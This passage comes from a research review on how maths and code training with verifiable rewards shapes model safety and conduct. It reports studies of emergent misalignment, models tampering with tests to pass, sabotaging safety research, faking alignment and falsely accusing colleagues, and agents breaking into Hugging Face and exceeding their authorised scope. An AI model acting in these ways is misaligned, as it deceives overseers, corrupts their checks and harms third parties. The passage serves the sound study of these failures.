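On the English questions about moral uncertainty, the code-trained model scored 25.5 percentage points higher than the model trained on general help. This gap disappeared when the test also included Malay and Hindi, but the code-trained model's advantage on questions about animals remained in other languages. Seawell and colleagues suggest that code interferes less with values the model learned earlier because code has less in common with those values than ordinary conversation does.

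They attribute the lost advantage mainly to Hindi. The code-trained model replied in Hindi to 60% of the Hindi questions, compared with 23% for the other model, and both models scored lower when they replied in Hindi. But the reported figures are inconsistent. The code-trained model was 5.3 points behind in Hindi and 0.8 points behind in Malay. If it was 25.5 points ahead in English, and each language counts equally, it should have been about 6 points ahead overall instead of 1 point behind. The reported totals imply an English lead of only about 3 points in that run. The large English gap therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

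The style of the training examples may also explain some of the difference. Answering factual questions and extracting information from a passage often require only a short reply, so the model trained on general help may have learned to be brief. It trailed the code-trained model most in explaining trade-offs, scoring 24.0% compared with 69.6%. A longer answer has more room to explain trade-offs, even if both models would choose the same action.

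The experiment used one base model, one judge model and few questions: 30 about animals in English and 67 about moral uncertainty in each language. Both copies in the main comparison learned by imitating written answers, not from a checker. When the researchers used GRPO, they scored even the coding answers with a reward model. Training on code again produced the higher score on the animal questions (30.3% against 15.4%), but a slightly lower one on moral uncertainty in three languages (25.9% against 28.0%).

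## Effects on safety and honest conduct

A checker that marks maths answers doesn't test whether the model would refuse to help with a fraud, admit that it couldn't finish a task or leave the test files alone. Training on maths can still change how the model behaves in these situations, because the same weights produce all its replies.

### Refusing harmful requests after RLVR

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on other material can weaken these refusals. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that RLVR avoids this problem. They compared six RLVR models, five trained on maths and one on code, with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. They also tested two models fine-tuned on written solutions, OpenThinker and s1.1. The 1,418 test prompts covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety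 and other kinds of harm, and a judge model classified each reply as harmful or not.

On average, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The table shows this share for the largest set of prompts, 1,000 from the BeaverTails collection.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
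| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (REINFORCE++, a similar method) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

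The average decrease in harmful replies after RLVR comes entirely from the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-focused model that already gave harmful replies to most of these prompts. In the other four models, the share of harmful replies rose by about 2.4 points across all the test prompts. The 5.8-point rise in the 32-billion-parameter model is well outside the margin of error. RLVR therefore did much less damage to safety than SFT in these tests, but it still made some models less safe.

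Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They assume that training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the penalty for changing the model. They treat each reply as following one of several paths, such as refusing or complying, with a fixed chance of earning the reward and a fixed chance of being safe. At the optimum, training has multiplied each path's probability by exp(g/β), where g is its chance of earning the reward, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If no reply to a harmful request can earn a reward, every multiplier is 1 and the model refuses as often as before. The share of safe replies also stays the same if a path's safety is statistically independent of its chance of reward.

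Real training may not meet these conditions. The argument treats each prompt separately, but maths training changes weights that the model also uses when it answers harmful requests. Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum.

For cases without independence, Cho and colleagues calculate a limit on how far safety can change, but it is very weak at the settings they use. With β at 0.001, a path that always earns the reward gains a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ in probability relative to one that never does, so almost all the probability moves to successful paths. If half the replies to a prompt earned the reward before training, the formula allows the share of safe replies to change by up to 100 percentage points, the largest change possible.

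### Reinforcement learning or imitation

By contrast, Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that ordinary reasoning training on maths or code can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Some of the affected models, including Huan and colleagues' maths model, were trained only with reinforcement learning (RL), so the choice between RL and supervised fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

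The choice between SFT and RLVR does seem to matter, though. The last three models in the table all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and SFT raised the share of harmful replies three to seven times as much as RLVR. One likely reason is that RLVR trains on-policy, which Huan and colleagues also credit for better transfer. But the three models also trained on different problems, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the method.

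Developers may be able to prevent much of the damage with a small amount of extra data. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance.

### Insecure code and wrong answers

Training on code can also affect conduct far outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general misconduct *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o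 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and did not appear after training on secure code.

Betley and colleagues also found no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code was insecure in both cases, so its content alone can't explain the misconduct. An assistant deceives a customer when it hides a security hole in their program, but not when it gives the same code to a teacher who asked for it for a lesson.

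Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including maths and science (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each subject, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set. They then asked these models 44 unrelated questions and counted only replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

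Training on wrong answers caused misalignment at similar rates in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. One copy of the model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Ordinary mistakes seem much less dangerous. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 5,039 poor answers that people had written to maths questions. Excluding versions of the model that often wrote incoherent text, less than 1% of its replies were misaligned. A maths collection with a few honest errors is therefore unlikely to have the same effect as one made up entirely of deliberately wrong answers.

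Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment that spreads beyond the training task. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong answers about health, law or cars, and the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward is only a number, so the model could not have copied its misconduct from written examples. The researchers think the training strengthened something the model had already learned. They didn't repeat this experiment with maths.

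### Why misconduct spreads

Their explanation is that the ordinary text used in pretraining contains many kinds of character, including villains, and a model that learns to predict this text also learns which traits go together. Training the model on deliberately bad answers strengthens the patterns it associates with characters who would give such answers, which also brings out those characters' other traits.

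Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned replies, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such replies less common.

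Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned replies up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can improve the models' conduct.

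None of these experiments tested replacing ordinary text with formal material, though this explanation might seem to support doing so, since the villains come from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models pretrained on more toxic text were easier to detoxify later, so removing such text could make detoxification harder.

### Repairing a model with good code

Training on good code can also improve a model's conduct. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a model misaligned by insecure code returned to 0% misalignment after training on only 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of replies misaligned. In both cases, narrow training improved answers to questions on other subjects. However, these results come from repairing a misaligned model, so they do not show that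 secure code would make an ordinary model more honest.

Such repairs may also be less complete than they look. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned replies less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%. In another experiment, models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations still gave misaligned replies when prompts resembled the coding examples.

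Dubiński and colleagues used conversations for these repairs, so they did not directly test whether secure code works better. But their results show that a developer who tests a model only on ordinary questions could easily miss the problem.

### Learning to cheat the checker

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can teach misconduct without any examples of it, if cheating earns the reward. Maths offers fewer opportunities for this than programming, because a coding agent can often edit the files that contain its tests, while a model that only submits a final answer can't tamper with the answer key.

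In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) combined a mathematical problem with a test that models could tamper with. The models had to make a target number from a set of given numbers and write the solution in one file, while a second file contained the test. They could cheat by changing the target to something easier or rewriting the test to accept anything. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

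The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had all passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. After further reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated 96% of the time, though an 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost never did. Some models also cheated on other programming problems. Developers often keep only the solutions that a checker accepts, but this can't remove cheating that the checker doesn't detect.

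### From cheating to wider misconduct

Models that learn to cheat on code may also misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about cheats, either in the prompt or through artificial documents. They then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's training system where those cheats worked. Afterwards, the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to share their developers' aims.

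The most reliable remedy tested was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but the misconduct does not spread to its other behavior. This resembles the result for educational code, since exploiting a test with permission is not dishonest.

Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested openly available models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt included hints about the cheats, all the models learned to cheat in most runs, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. The highest average misconduct score was 6.4% in the paper's highlighted runs with hints, and 12.8% when models learned about the cheats from artificial documents. Scores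 varied widely between tests. In one test, where a model could expand its own role by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking the rules, one Olmo model did so in 65% of trials.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that a correct program would fail. The model could still pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it did so almost every time, and its misconduct on other evaluations clearly increased. Inoculation prompting kept misconduct close to the level of models that never cheated, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit.

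Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same protection before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as harmless. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will affect it.

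Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting in their SFT experiments prevented misconduct on ordinary questions, but prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could still trigger it, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model learned from its own answers, which is closer to how RLVR works.

### The same tasks with a stricter grader

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that checkable training can push conduct in either direction. Two copies of a model from the o3-mini family were trained on the same kinds of programming task. The copy with a weak grader, which missed changes to the tests, was cheating about 80% of the time by the end, while the copy with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

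Neither copy gave misaligned replies to the 44 standard questions. But the copy with the weak grader became more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. Both kinds of misconduct became less common during training in the copy with the strict grader. The subject was the same for both copies, so the difference came from the quality of the checking. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and a grader strict enough for these tasks may still miss more sophisticated cheating.

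### Skill and conduct in 2026

Recent AI systems show that strong mathematical skill does not guarantee reliable conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Their focus on the scorer resembles reward hacking, but they attacked another company's systems.

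In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That month, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A developer can therefore build models that excel at checkable mathematics and still be unable to rely on their conduct.

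These cases do not show that mathematics training caused the misconduct. Commercial models also train on ordinary text, code, human preferences and long tasks with software tools, and any of these could have contributed. To find the cause, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of mathematics and compare how often they exceed their instructions.
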